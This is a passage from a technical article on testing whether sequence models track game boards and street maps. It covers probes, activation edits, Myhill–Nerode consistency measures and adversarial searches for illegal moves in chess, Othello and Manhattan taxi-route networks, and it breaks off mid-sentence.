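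The structure of a transformer helps explain this. The vector from the last layer is used only to compute the probabilities of the next token. By then the network has mostly turned the position into a choice, so any remaining board information may be left over from earlier layers. Consistent with this, the probes of Davis and colleagues were most accurate at layers seven and eight of 12.

Balogh and Jelasity's probe also covers only the first half of the network's move prediction. After White's move e2e4, the probe reads the vector at the token e4, from which the network predicts the starting square of Black's reply. The network predicts the ending square one token later, from a different vector that the probe never reads. If the network moves a bishop like a rook, the error occurs at that later step.

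Their evidence therefore suggests that the position decoded from the last layer, at the end of a move, has little influence on the reply. It does not show that these 24 networks don't use a board, because an earlier layer could hold a position that does influence the reply.

### Detecting illegal moves from the activations

A network may represent the board correctly without applying the rules to it. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for signs of the rules themselves in OthelloGPT's activations. They replaced one move in each of a set of legal games with an illegal one. The illegal move placed a disc on an occupied square, placed a disc where it trapped nothing, or would have been legal only for the opponent.

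A linear probe on a late-middle layer distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89% accuracy. When Cao and colleagues picked one legal and one illegal move at random, the probe gave the illegal one the higher score 94% of the time. Another probe classified moves by which rule they broke, if any, with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next and treats a sudden drop in that distance as a sign of an illegal move. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% when they first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a small number of active features. At its best cut-off, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones, which is far too many for a reliable alarm.

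The researchers supplied the illegal moves in these experiments, so the results show that the activations differ after a rule violation but do not show that the network uses this information to avoid one. Cao and colleagues leave that causal question to future work.

A tester could train the same kind of probe on the chess networks, using legal moves and inserted illegal ones, then apply it to the illegal replies that IMO provokes. If the probe flagged most of them, the network would contain information about its mistake immediately after making it. The fault would then probably lie more in how the network chooses a move than in how it tracks the pieces.

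### An experiment that could settle the question

Balogh and Jelasity did not edit their networks' activations, but they have released the networks, so others could. A tester would first train a probe for each of the 12 layers at every token of a move, labelling each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. The edit should then change which moves *other* pieces can make, since deleting the piece the network would move is open to the suppression objection.

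The position after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 offers a good test. Suppose the tester deletes Black's pawn on d7 from the activations but leaves the input moves unchanged. On the edited board, the bishop on c8 can move to g4, because the pawn no longer blocks it. The knight on c6 can no longer move to d4, because it now shields the king on e8 from the bishop on b5. A network that applies the rules to its decoded board should make c8g4 more likely and c6d4 less likely. The next-token Random-10M network would give the clearest result, since it wasn't trained to avoid bad moves.

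The tester should make the same edit one layer at a time and then in several layers together, because a later layer can undo an edit. In an example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the edited one restored the original disc. Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT changed its predictions only when they edited enough layers. The tester must also make the edit at the token for the starting square, because the network predicts the ending square from that token. As a control, the tester should repeat the edits with random vectors of equal length.

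A second experiment would remove information instead of changing it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes this method, which deletes a property from a network's activations and measures how much worse the network does at its main task. For chess, the tester should remove one square at a time. Deleting the whole board at once could delete everything else in the activation vector, because a probe separates 13 classes with up to 12 independent directions per square, and 64 × 12 is 768, the full size of the vector.

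If edits to the middle layers change the moves but edits to the last layer don't, the networks use a board representation, and Balogh and Jelasity probed the wrong layer. If edits don't change the moves at any layer, even in ordinary positions, Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion will be much stronger. The Lichess networks will probably respond to edits, since Karvonen's networks learned from the same Lichess games and did respond.

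The results of these edits are harder to predict in the positions just before an illegal move. The tester should repeat the edits there, using the sequences that IMO finds, because a network might use its decoded board in ordinary games but a cruder method when play becomes strange. An average over ordinary positions would hide this difference.

A quicker first step is to rerun BSO with a probe on the seventh or eighth layer. Doing 1,000 runs would take about four and a half hours at the speed of the original attack on the next-token Random-10M network. If BSO then caused many more illegal moves, the choice of layer would explain its earlier weakness.

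## What caused the failures of a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 1.5 billion parameters on random walks through Manhattan, and concluded from its output that it was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the same network and edited it, much as Karvonen edited the board inside chess networks. Both groups agree that the network makes illegal turns, but they interpret those turns differently.

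### Comparing histories instead of searching for errors

Vafa and colleagues compared the continuations that a network allows after different routes. Their method comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states in which the current state and the action determine the next state. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of sequences exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

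Two histories that lead to the same state have the same legal continuations. For any two different states of the smallest automaton, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues test the first property with a measure called compression and the second with one called distinction.

A map with six intersections shows how they work. The arrows are one-way streets, except for the two-way street between 3 and 6.

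```
1 → 2 → 3
↓   ↓   ↕
4 → 5 → 6
```

Every route starts at 1, and there are no destinations. The routes ES (east, then south) and SE both lead to 5, where the only legal turn is E. A model passes the compression test here if it accepts the same continuations after both routes.

The route S leads to 4, where the only legal turn is E, the same as at 5, so looking only at the next turn is not enough to distinguish them. But EE is legal from 4 and illegal from 5, because 6 has no exit to the east. A model passes the distinction test if it accepts EE after S and rejects it after ES.

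Vafa and colleagues call the shortest distinguishing continuations the Myhill–Nerode boundary. In the small map, the boundary from 4 to 5 contains only EE. In cumulative Connect-4, the boundary can be much further away. They give an example of two boards that have the same legal next moves and that no sequence of fewer than four moves can distinguish. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves also do not distinguish them.

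The three scores are averages of the following quantities over many pairs of histories:

- Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- Distinction precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really is legal after the first history and illegal after the second.
- Compression precision uses two histories that lead to the same state. It is 1 if the model's boundary between them is empty, and 0 otherwise.

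In the taxi data, a state is a pair of current intersection and destination, which makes about 21 million states for 4,580 intersections. There are too many possible continuations to check them all, so for each pair of routes, the compression test samples 30 complete continuations after the first route. The pair passes only if every turn in all 30 also has a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01, after the second route.

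### The scores and the reconstructed map

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores for legal next turns are perfect only after rounding. The model trained on random walks distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but half the time it treats two routes differently even though they lead to the same state. Its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues looked only at the next turn, so the differences arise later in the continuations.

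The two Othello networks from Li and colleagues also scored very differently on the same measures. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues determined the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

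Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations, and one route from the network for each pair. A program followed the routes through Manhattan's real intersections and drew a real street wherever one matched the turn. Otherwise it added a false street to an intersection within half a mile, choosing the intersection that let it follow the most later turns. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

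For comparison, they took correct routes and changed one direction in 20% of them, to match the share of faulty routes the network had produced. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the network's map was. They concluded that the network's map was not just a correct map with a few transcription errors.

This comparison makes isolated errors an unlikely explanation, but the network could still have the right map and track its position on it incorrectly. Changing a single direction in a correct route leaves later turns that still fit the real streets, so adding one false street may be enough to make the route fit the map. If the network confuses two intersections, its later turns may fit the wrong location, and the program may have to add several false streets.

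### What adversarial search detects and these measures do not

Suppose a model on the small map treats 5 as if it were 4, and 6 as if it were 5. It passes the compression test because it makes the same mistake after ES as after SE. It fails the distinction test because it accepts EE after both S and ES. An adversary can also make it fail by writing ESE, which leads to 6. The model then predicts another E, but only N is legal there.

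Compression can also find a fault that a search with greedy decoding misses. Suppose a second model assigns the illegal turn S a probability of 3% after ES and 0.5% after SE, with the remaining probability on E. Greedy decoding chooses E both times. With ε at 1%, the model accepts S after ES but not after SE. The test detects this difference if any of the 30 continuations sampled after ES begins with S, which happens about 60% of the time. The pair passes with ε at 5% because the model rejects S both times, and it can pass with ε at 0.1% because the model accepts S both times.

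A sound model can also fail the compression test. Two routes may lead to the same state, where two turns are legal. If the model gives nearly all its probability to one turn after the first route and to the other turn after the second, it is inconsistent even though it breaks no rule.

The threshold also has a large effect on the real random-walk network:

| ε | Compression | Distinction recall |
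|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Compression at ε = 0.01 is 0.46 here but 0.50 in the main results because these scores come from a smaller sample. Vafa and colleagues point out that the network doesn't score well on every measure at any threshold. But with ε at 0.0001, it looks much closer to coherent than the main result suggests. Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc, and their adversary works without one.

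Comparing histories also works only for finite automata, and the tester must produce two histories that lead to the same state. To find such pairs in Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that appeared in at least two games. An adversary needs only a list of legal actions, so it can also test a model on brackets nested to unlimited depth, which no finite automaton can track. But it looks only for illegal continuations, whereas distinction recall also falls when a model leaves out legal ones.

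### The map inside the network

To find out how the random-walk network represents an intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations over many visits to that intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. They call the resulting direction the intersection's feature. At layer 18 of 48, they could decode 99.6% of intersections correctly on at least nine visits in ten, using routes not included in the averaging.

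They then passed each intersection's average activation at layer 31 directly to the network's output stage and counted every turn with a probability above 1% as legal. This gave the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections.

The network also encodes where the streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict the feature of the next intersection. The probes identified the next intersection correctly 89.2% of the time when starting from intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

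Accurate decoding does not prove that the network uses its map, as the chess probes showed. Beckmann and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's position without changing the input. They chose scenes where the taxi was one turn from its destination, subtracted the feature for its real position at layer 11, and added the feature for another intersection that was also one turn away but required a different turn. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93.0% of 200 scenes. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8.0% of scenes when the edit used features of random intersections.

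A separate part of the activations encodes the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this "goal compass", the network reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away on only 23% of trips, down from 94%. At least 99.5% of its turns were still legal, so the network can follow the streets without this information.

The 99.4% figure describes averages over many visits, which cancel much of the variation between one visit and the next. It shows what the network has learned about an intersection, but not that the network will apply this knowledge on every visit.

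### How an accurate map can lead to illegal turns

The network stores 4,516 intersection features in activation vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among the features. The features therefore overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between a feature and the one closest to it averages 48.1°, so a signal for one intersection also activates that other feature at about 67% of the signal's strength (the cosine of 48.1°).

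Suppose the signal for the taxi's true position has a strength of 400. The closest neighbour then has an activation of about 267, so unrelated activity, or noise, must add more than 133 before the wrong intersection becomes stronger. If the true signal drops to 200, the neighbour's activation falls to 134, and noise of just over 66 is enough.

Many such mix-ups do no harm, because the network tends to give similar features to intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues call this tendency affordance packing. For 91% of intersections, the feature is closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to the average for any other group. If the network mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover its position from the features it stored at earlier stops.

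An earlier study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), took a less favourable view of this kind of grouping. It retrained Othello networks on small artificial tasks and found that they generalised according to the set of legal next moves rather than the full board. It took this as a sign that the networks had not learned the world model. In the taxi network, the same tendency exists alongside a detailed map and limits the damage when features interfere.

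The signal for the true position is weakest when the taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination. This was rare in training because a typical random walk began only nine moves from its destination. In the routes used to reconstruct the map, a set Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test, the typical distance was 32 moves. States with at least 60 moves made and 20 still to go were 0.1% of states on ordinary held-out routes and 5.4% of states in the stress test, but 57.4% of the stress test's illegal turns occurred in them.

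In the stress test, 81% of rides reached their destination and 8.5% included an illegal turn. The others stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal turns by the network's internal state just before each one:

| Kind of failure | Share of illegal turns | What happens inside the network | Illegal probability removed by clearing the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
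| Fatal slip | 25% | An overlapping feature for a wrong intersection becomes strongest | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The right feature is strongest, but others still promote an illegal turn | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The true signal is very weak, and an unrelated feature is strongest | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop early appears, together with strong noise | 74% |

Most of the remaining 6% were due to chance. The stress test samples each turn at random, and in these cases the network had given all illegal turns a combined probability below 0.1%.

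The last column is the main evidence that interference causes the failures, because random edits of the same size had much less effect. Beckmann and colleagues also produced the failures deliberately. In 400 states where the network had located the taxi correctly, they strengthened a partly active feature for a wrong intersection. At the greatest strength they tried, the network's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and the illegal choice was always a turn that would have been legal at the wrong intersection. Adding random directions of the same strength caused an illegal choice in 12% of cases.

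### Detours and the fall in compression

Adversarial detours at 75% of turns also keep the taxi far from its destination late in the trip. In 10,000 trips, the network made an illegal turn on 25.6%, stopped at the wrong place on 10.7% and reached the destination on 63.6%. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal turns in the same way and classed 49% as full corruption.

For the compression test, they first examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the network's activations at the end of both routes decoded to the correct intersection, so the network still represented the location correctly when the two routes met.

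They then took pairs of 12-move routes to 60 intersections and changed only the destination:

| Moves to the destination | Typical length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Across all distances, both routes still decoded to the right intersection in 99.8% of cases. Compression probably falls because distant destinations put the taxi in situations where the network loses its place more often. Longer continuations also give the network more chances to fail, but this is a less likely reason because compression falls from 0.700 to 0.167 over the last three rows, where the continuations are almost the same length. A pair needs all 30 continuations to pass, so a few errors are enough to fail it.

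The compression test still detects a real inconsistency. If the network treated the two routes as fully equivalent, it would give every continuation, including illegal turns, the same probability after both, and the pair would pass. When a pair fails, the network must therefore retain some difference between the histories, even if the decoded position is the same. A low score is good evidence of that difference, but poor evidence that the network's map contains the wrong streets.

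### Reinforcing the correct position

As a further check, Beckmann and colleagues added the feature for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11 after every turn. This strengthened the position signal but did not indicate which turns were legal.

| Measure | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour trips completed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
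| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The edit removed about two thirds of the failures in the stress test, so an unreliable sense of position explains most of them. It helped less with the other two tests, where more than a quarter of detour trips and almost a third of compression pairs still failed. Some of those failures may come from noise that the edit left in place, or from stopping too early.

These edits can't be used as they are to repair a working system, because the researchers had to know the taxi's true position at each step to clear the noise or strengthen the right signal. A program that tracks that position on a map could have excluded the illegal turns without the edits.

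### Five networks compared

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the two shortest-path networks and to two smaller networks that Teoh and colleagues had trained on random walks. One of the smaller networks was trained by next-token prediction and the other with NextLat. The first three columns of results describe the map inside each network, and the last three describe its output.

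| Network | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersection predicted | Exact legal turns | Stress rides with no illegal turn | Detour trips completed | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
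| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, small, NextLat | 99.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.56 |

For the shortest-path networks, the internal measurements support what Vafa and colleagues concluded from the output. Always guessing the most common set of legal turns would be right for 9.6% of intersections, and these networks do only moderately better. Both networks do encode roughly which direction the destination is in, even though they lack a good map of the streets.

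The measurements depend partly on how the researchers extract the features. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, an ordinary probe identified the taxi's position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaged features. But edits that used the probe's directions changed the next turn as intended in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averaged features. The network seems to contain position information that it hardly uses to choose a turn.

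The smaller random-walk networks behave better, although their maps are about equally good. They lose track of their location less often. In the stress test, a wrong intersection is the strongest at 1.52% of steps in the large network, 0.56% in the small one and 0.24% in the one trained with NextLat. The small networks were also trained for longer, so size may not be the reason.

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a small random-walk network themselves and measured it as it learned:

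| Training step | Exact legal turns | Intersections decoded reliably | Stress rides with no illegal turn | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.40 |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 3.3% | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 48.5% | 0.08 |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 87.0% | 0.33 |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 0.48 |

After 10,000 steps, the features encoded the exact legal turns for 99.4% of intersections, the same share as in the large network. Yet more than half of the stress-test rides included an illegal turn. Encoding the legal turns at each intersection is not enough if the network often fails to distinguish one intersection from another. The network's behaviour corresponds much more closely to how reliably individual intersections can be decoded.

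In the first row, the network scored 0.40 on compression even though it could hardly complete a ride without an error. It could get this score because two histories can also agree on wrong continuations. Beckmann and colleagues therefore recommend trusting a high compression score only if the network also does its task reasonably well.

### What the illegal turns do and do not establish

The random-walk network is unsound because it makes illegal turns in the detour test, which forces only legal turns and otherwise uses greedy decoding. The IMO search rule would probably find failures on more trips, and it would take little compute because no intersection has more than four exits.

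But these failures do not show that the network lacks a map. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on language models, argues that a failure shows a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity. The paper relies on the distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, how well it shows that knowledge in practice. Beckmann and colleagues found that interference inside the taxi network reduced its performance without removing its competence.

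The distinction also limits what success can prove. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns against treating good performance as sufficient evidence of competence. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a tic-tac-toe program that looks up each move sequence in a table. The program could predict every board perfectly, yet they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to examine the mechanism itself to identify it.

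Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it by a network's internals, requiring a simple function from the network's activations to a simplified version of the world. There is good evidence that the random-walk network has a world model under that kind of definition, but it fails Vafa and colleagues' standard of recovery, which concerns only the output.

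Someone who relies on the network's directions has good reason to prefer the second standard, because an accurate map is little help if the network loses track of its location on long trips. Vafa, Chang and colleagues argue that internal measurements may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) also argues that findings about mechanisms are difficult to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. The network is a strong example in their favour, since it got 99.4% of its legal-turn sets correct but made illegal turns on most of its stress-test rides.

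The internal map also falls short of the original hope that a sequence model could map a city nobody had surveyed. Beckmann and colleagues found the features by labelling each activation with the taxi's true intersection, which they knew from the existing map. They showed that the network had learned Manhattan's streets, but their method would not recover the streets of an unknown city from its routes alone.

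The diagnosis matters to a developer who wants to improve the network. If streets were missing from its map, it would need training routes that covered them, but if it loses track of its position far from the destination, it needs more long trips, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest. A developer could test their explanation by training two networks on the same number of turns, with many more long trips in one training set. If the explanation is right, the network trained on more long trips should make fewer illegal turns, even if its map is no better.

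## Using the test beyond games and maps

The chess test needs a model that continues sequences, access to the model's probabilities, and a program that implements every rule. Other domains often lack at least one of these, so the tester has to change the search or accept a weaker result.

### Networks that judge strings

Eight years before the chess test, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, looked for errors in networks that classify strings instead of writing them. Their recurrent networks read a string one symbol at a time, update an internal state, and finally decide whether the string belongs to a certain language. To extract a finite automaton from each network, they used L*, an algorithm from 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of question:

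- A membership query asks whether one particular string belongs to the language.
- An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher has to supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

The trained network acts as the teacher. It can answer a membership query by classifying the string, but answering an equivalence query would require comparing the network with L*'s automaton on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's internal states into regions and treating each region as one state. Their program follows both automata in parallel until it finds a string they classify differently, then runs that string through the network. If the network's classification differs from that of L*'s automaton, the string is a counterexample. If it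 differs from that of the rough automaton, one of the regions combines states that behave differently, so the program splits that region and starts again.

A counterexample shows that the network differs from L*'s current guess, but that guess may be wrong, so the tester also has to check each counterexample against the real rules. One network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search took 1.60 seconds to find that this network accepts 25.net, which has no @ sign. Three of the seven counterexamples it found were real errors by the network. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds.

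Another network correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings of brackets and letters. Each automaton that L* built for it could match brackets only up to a certain nesting depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. After several rounds, the search found a string that the network accepted even though its brackets were unbalanced.

The search can find errors long before L* has a useful description of the network. After 178 seconds on the email network, L* had a 134-state automaton that did hardly better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues also point out that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network. L* cannot handle chess because the game has far too many positions.

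Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, extended the method to small one-layer transformers. A Moore machine is an automaton that labels each state, and the label can be more informative than "accept" or "reject", such as a list of the symbols that may come next.

One of Adriaensen and Maene's languages contains only strings of ones. Its automaton has an accepting state and a "garbage" state, which a string enters at the first zero and never leaves. When they trained transformers only on valid strings, the extracted automata had no garbage state and accepted every string. No valid string passes through that state, so the training data contained no examples of it. This is the difficulty behind Gold's theorem: a learner that sees only valid strings cannot tell from them that the language it has guessed is too large.

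The missing state would not matter for a generative model. Soundness concerns only what a model does after valid sequences, so a model that always continues with another one is sound for this language. Unlike a classifier, it does not have to recognise invalid strings, only avoid producing them.

The Moore machine method could also test generators if the label of each state were the token that the model would output there. The tester would follow the extracted machine and the true rules together, allowing only valid steps, and look for an invalid output. For the step-counting model of the three-room walker, the extracted machine needs only two states, one for an even number of steps and one for an odd number:

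| Steps so far | Room | Number of steps | Model's output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Even | R | Yes |
| R | Middle | Odd | L | Yes |
| RR | Right | Even | R | No |

There are only six combinations of room and state, so a search can check them all. Finding no invalid output would prove the extracted machine sound, but the network could still produce invalid output if the machine doesn't match it exactly.

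### Language models reached only by prompts

Many companies let outsiders send prompts to their language models but don't show them the probability of every possible reply. IMO, the search rule that looks for likely illegal replies, needs those probabilities, so a tester cannot compute it as defined. Choosing moves at random is the only strategy that works without changes.

A tester could estimate IMO's score by trying each legal move, requesting several replies and counting the illegal ones. With 30 legal moves and ten replies to each, this takes 300 requests per turn. Even then, if the model replied illegally to a certain move 10% of the time, the tester would see no illegal replies to that move in 35% of trials. The method is also expensive. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, report that an ordinary game against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol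 at high reasoning often cost more than $15. At $15 per ordinary game, a game with 300 times as many requests would cost about $4,500.

A rule that takes much less computation is to give check whenever possible. In their tests on random arrangements of pieces, Pleiss and colleagues found that GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9% of positions where it was in check and 0.9% of the others. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 99.3% and 87.8%. The adversary needs only the validity checker to identify the moves that give check, and it might also choose the checks that leave the fewest legal replies. The test positions did not come from real games, so a tester would have to measure how well the rule works in play.

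Most researchers have instead asked language models questions about the state of a small world. In the seating puzzles of Vafa and colleagues, three people sit in three seats, and each statement rules out some arrangements. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "C is in seat 3, B is in seat 2", so a consistent model should accept the same further statements after both. The best of the eight models they tested in 2024 did so for 53% of the states. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method can be used without probabilities by asking the model whether a statement is possible.

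Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of a chess game and asked it to write down the resulting position. They compared the true and written positions by the moves each allows. A written position with a missing king can match the true one on 63 of 64 squares (98%) but make no sense as a chess position.

Their measure is the share of random four-move continuations legal from the written position that are also legal from the true one. The average fell from about 0.6 after short openings to 0.015 after the longest ones. If each move had the same chance of being legal, that chance would have fallen from 88% to 35%, since 0.88⁴ is about 0.6 and 0.35⁴ is about 0.015. Harang and colleagues caution that the results depend on the wording of the prompt, and that a model may track a position without being able to write it out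 correctly.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested newer models. They took positions from chess puzzles, played 14 random legal moves from each to make them less familiar, and asked questions with answers that a program could check. One question asked for a legal move. These are the error rates over 50 positions:

| Model | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 26% |
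| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 86% |

GPT-5.5's 0% error rate on fifty questions does not show that it is sound, because its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The models could probably see the board when they had to name a legal move, since Liu and colleagues describe hiding it only in their memory questions. Those questions were about captures in a long sequence of moves, and GPT-5.5 made no errors on them with extended reasoning but was wrong 85.4% of the time without it.

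Kimi K2.6's error rate fell from 86% to 44% when the prompt also included a one-line description of the position, even though the description had two pieces swapped. The slightly wrong description apparently still helped, perhaps because the model had trouble reading the drawn board.

### Frontier models without a board

The closest match to the original test is blindfold chess, in which the model sees only the moves. No published work seems to give the share of legal moves for the strongest models of late 2026 in ordinary chess under this condition, without tools. Several projects come close:

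- *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) presents blindfold games by the Fugu system against three unnamed frontier models and the chess engine Stockfish. They are four selected games, so they give no error rate.
- *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) uses Chinese chess. After each move, the model learns only what moved, what was captured, whether there is a check, and the balance of material. It forfeits if it makes three illegal moves in one turn.
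- *Game Arena* (2026) gives models the current position as well as the earlier moves, but no list of legal moves. Models can retry after an illegal move.

Frontier models have become much better at chess. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol on the scale used by the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. A model that constantly lost track of the pieces could hardly play this well. But a rating is based on games against opponents who are trying to win, and an adversary trying to make the model play illegal moves would choose different positions.

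Nobody seems to have published such a search against a frontier model. A first attempt could compare random moves with a strategy of giving check, using 100 blindfold games for each. At $15 per game, this would cost about $3,000. The tester should keep the exact prompt, model version and replies, because the same prompt can produce different replies.

### Domains where a program knows only some of the rules

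In many domains, nobody can write a complete validity checker:

| Domain | What a program can check | What it cannot reliably check |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Grammar and, in many languages, types and undeclared names | Whether the code always finishes, or does what its author wanted |
| Molecules written as text | Matching brackets and ring labels, and the number of bonds on each atom | Whether a chemist could make the molecule, or whether it would work as a drug |
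| Formal proofs | Whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended |

In chess, the same checker restricts the adversary and judges the model's replies. When only some of the rules are known, the two tasks need different checkers. A permissive checker, which rejects only sequences that break a known rule, is enough to judge the replies, because a reply that breaks a known rule is invalid whatever the unknown rules are. But an adversary restricted only by this checker could break an unknown rule itself, and the model's next error would then not count against soundness. The adversary therefore needs a strict checker that accepts only sequences known to be valid, even if it rejects many other valid ones.

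For molecules, the adversary could be restricted to the beginnings of strings from a database of compounds that chemists have already made. The program would check the brackets, ring labels and bonds in the model's continuation. The search would cover only a small part of chemistry, but every failure it found would start from part of a real compound.

The checker must also handle unfinished sequences. A compiler rejects most half-written programs, although the next lines might complete them. In SMILES, a common notation for molecules, C1CC is not yet valid because its ring label is open, but adding a final 1 turns it into cyclopropane. C(C)(C)(C)(C)C gives one carbon atom five bonds, and nothing added later can correct this. The tester should count a failure only when no continuation can repair the sequence, or when the model ends it with the error still there.

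In a proof, a checker such as Lean can accept a step that leads to a dead end, and no program can decide in general whether an unfinished proof can still be completed. A tester can measure whether the model always proposes a step the checker accepts, but the model could pass by making harmless steps forever.

### Why not simply block illegal outputs?

Anyone who has a validity checker can also use it to reject the model's illegal outputs, so measuring how often the model produces them may seem pointless.

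Blocking works well for many practical purposes. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition between language models. They had the same model write a program to check its moves. Whenever the program failed in play, the model revised it using the error messages. A search kept several versions and favoured those that allowed the fewest illegal moves.

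Lou and colleagues got working programs for all 145 games they tried, after an average of 14.5 rounds per game and 64 for chess. In new test runs, every action was legal. With its program, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. A developer who only wants a legal chess player should therefore use a filter.

But the filter must be correct. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a complete simulator for each of ten games, and a planning program used the simulators to choose moves. They note that this method avoids illegal moves only if the simulator is correct. The simulators were correct for all five games without hidden information, including a new variant of chess. For the card game gin rummy, the simulator still failed about a quarter of its checks on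 new games after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the game's complicated scoring was the cause.

A filter that passes a random check can also contain rare errors, as Aguilar Martín found for simulators of this kind. To look for them, the adversarial test can use the filter in place of the model, with the adversary searching for a valid sequence after which the filter and a trusted checker disagree. Such a search might find faults like the en passant error in early versions of python-chess.

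Even a perfect filter changes only the output. Take the position after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 again, and suppose that a network gives these probabilities:

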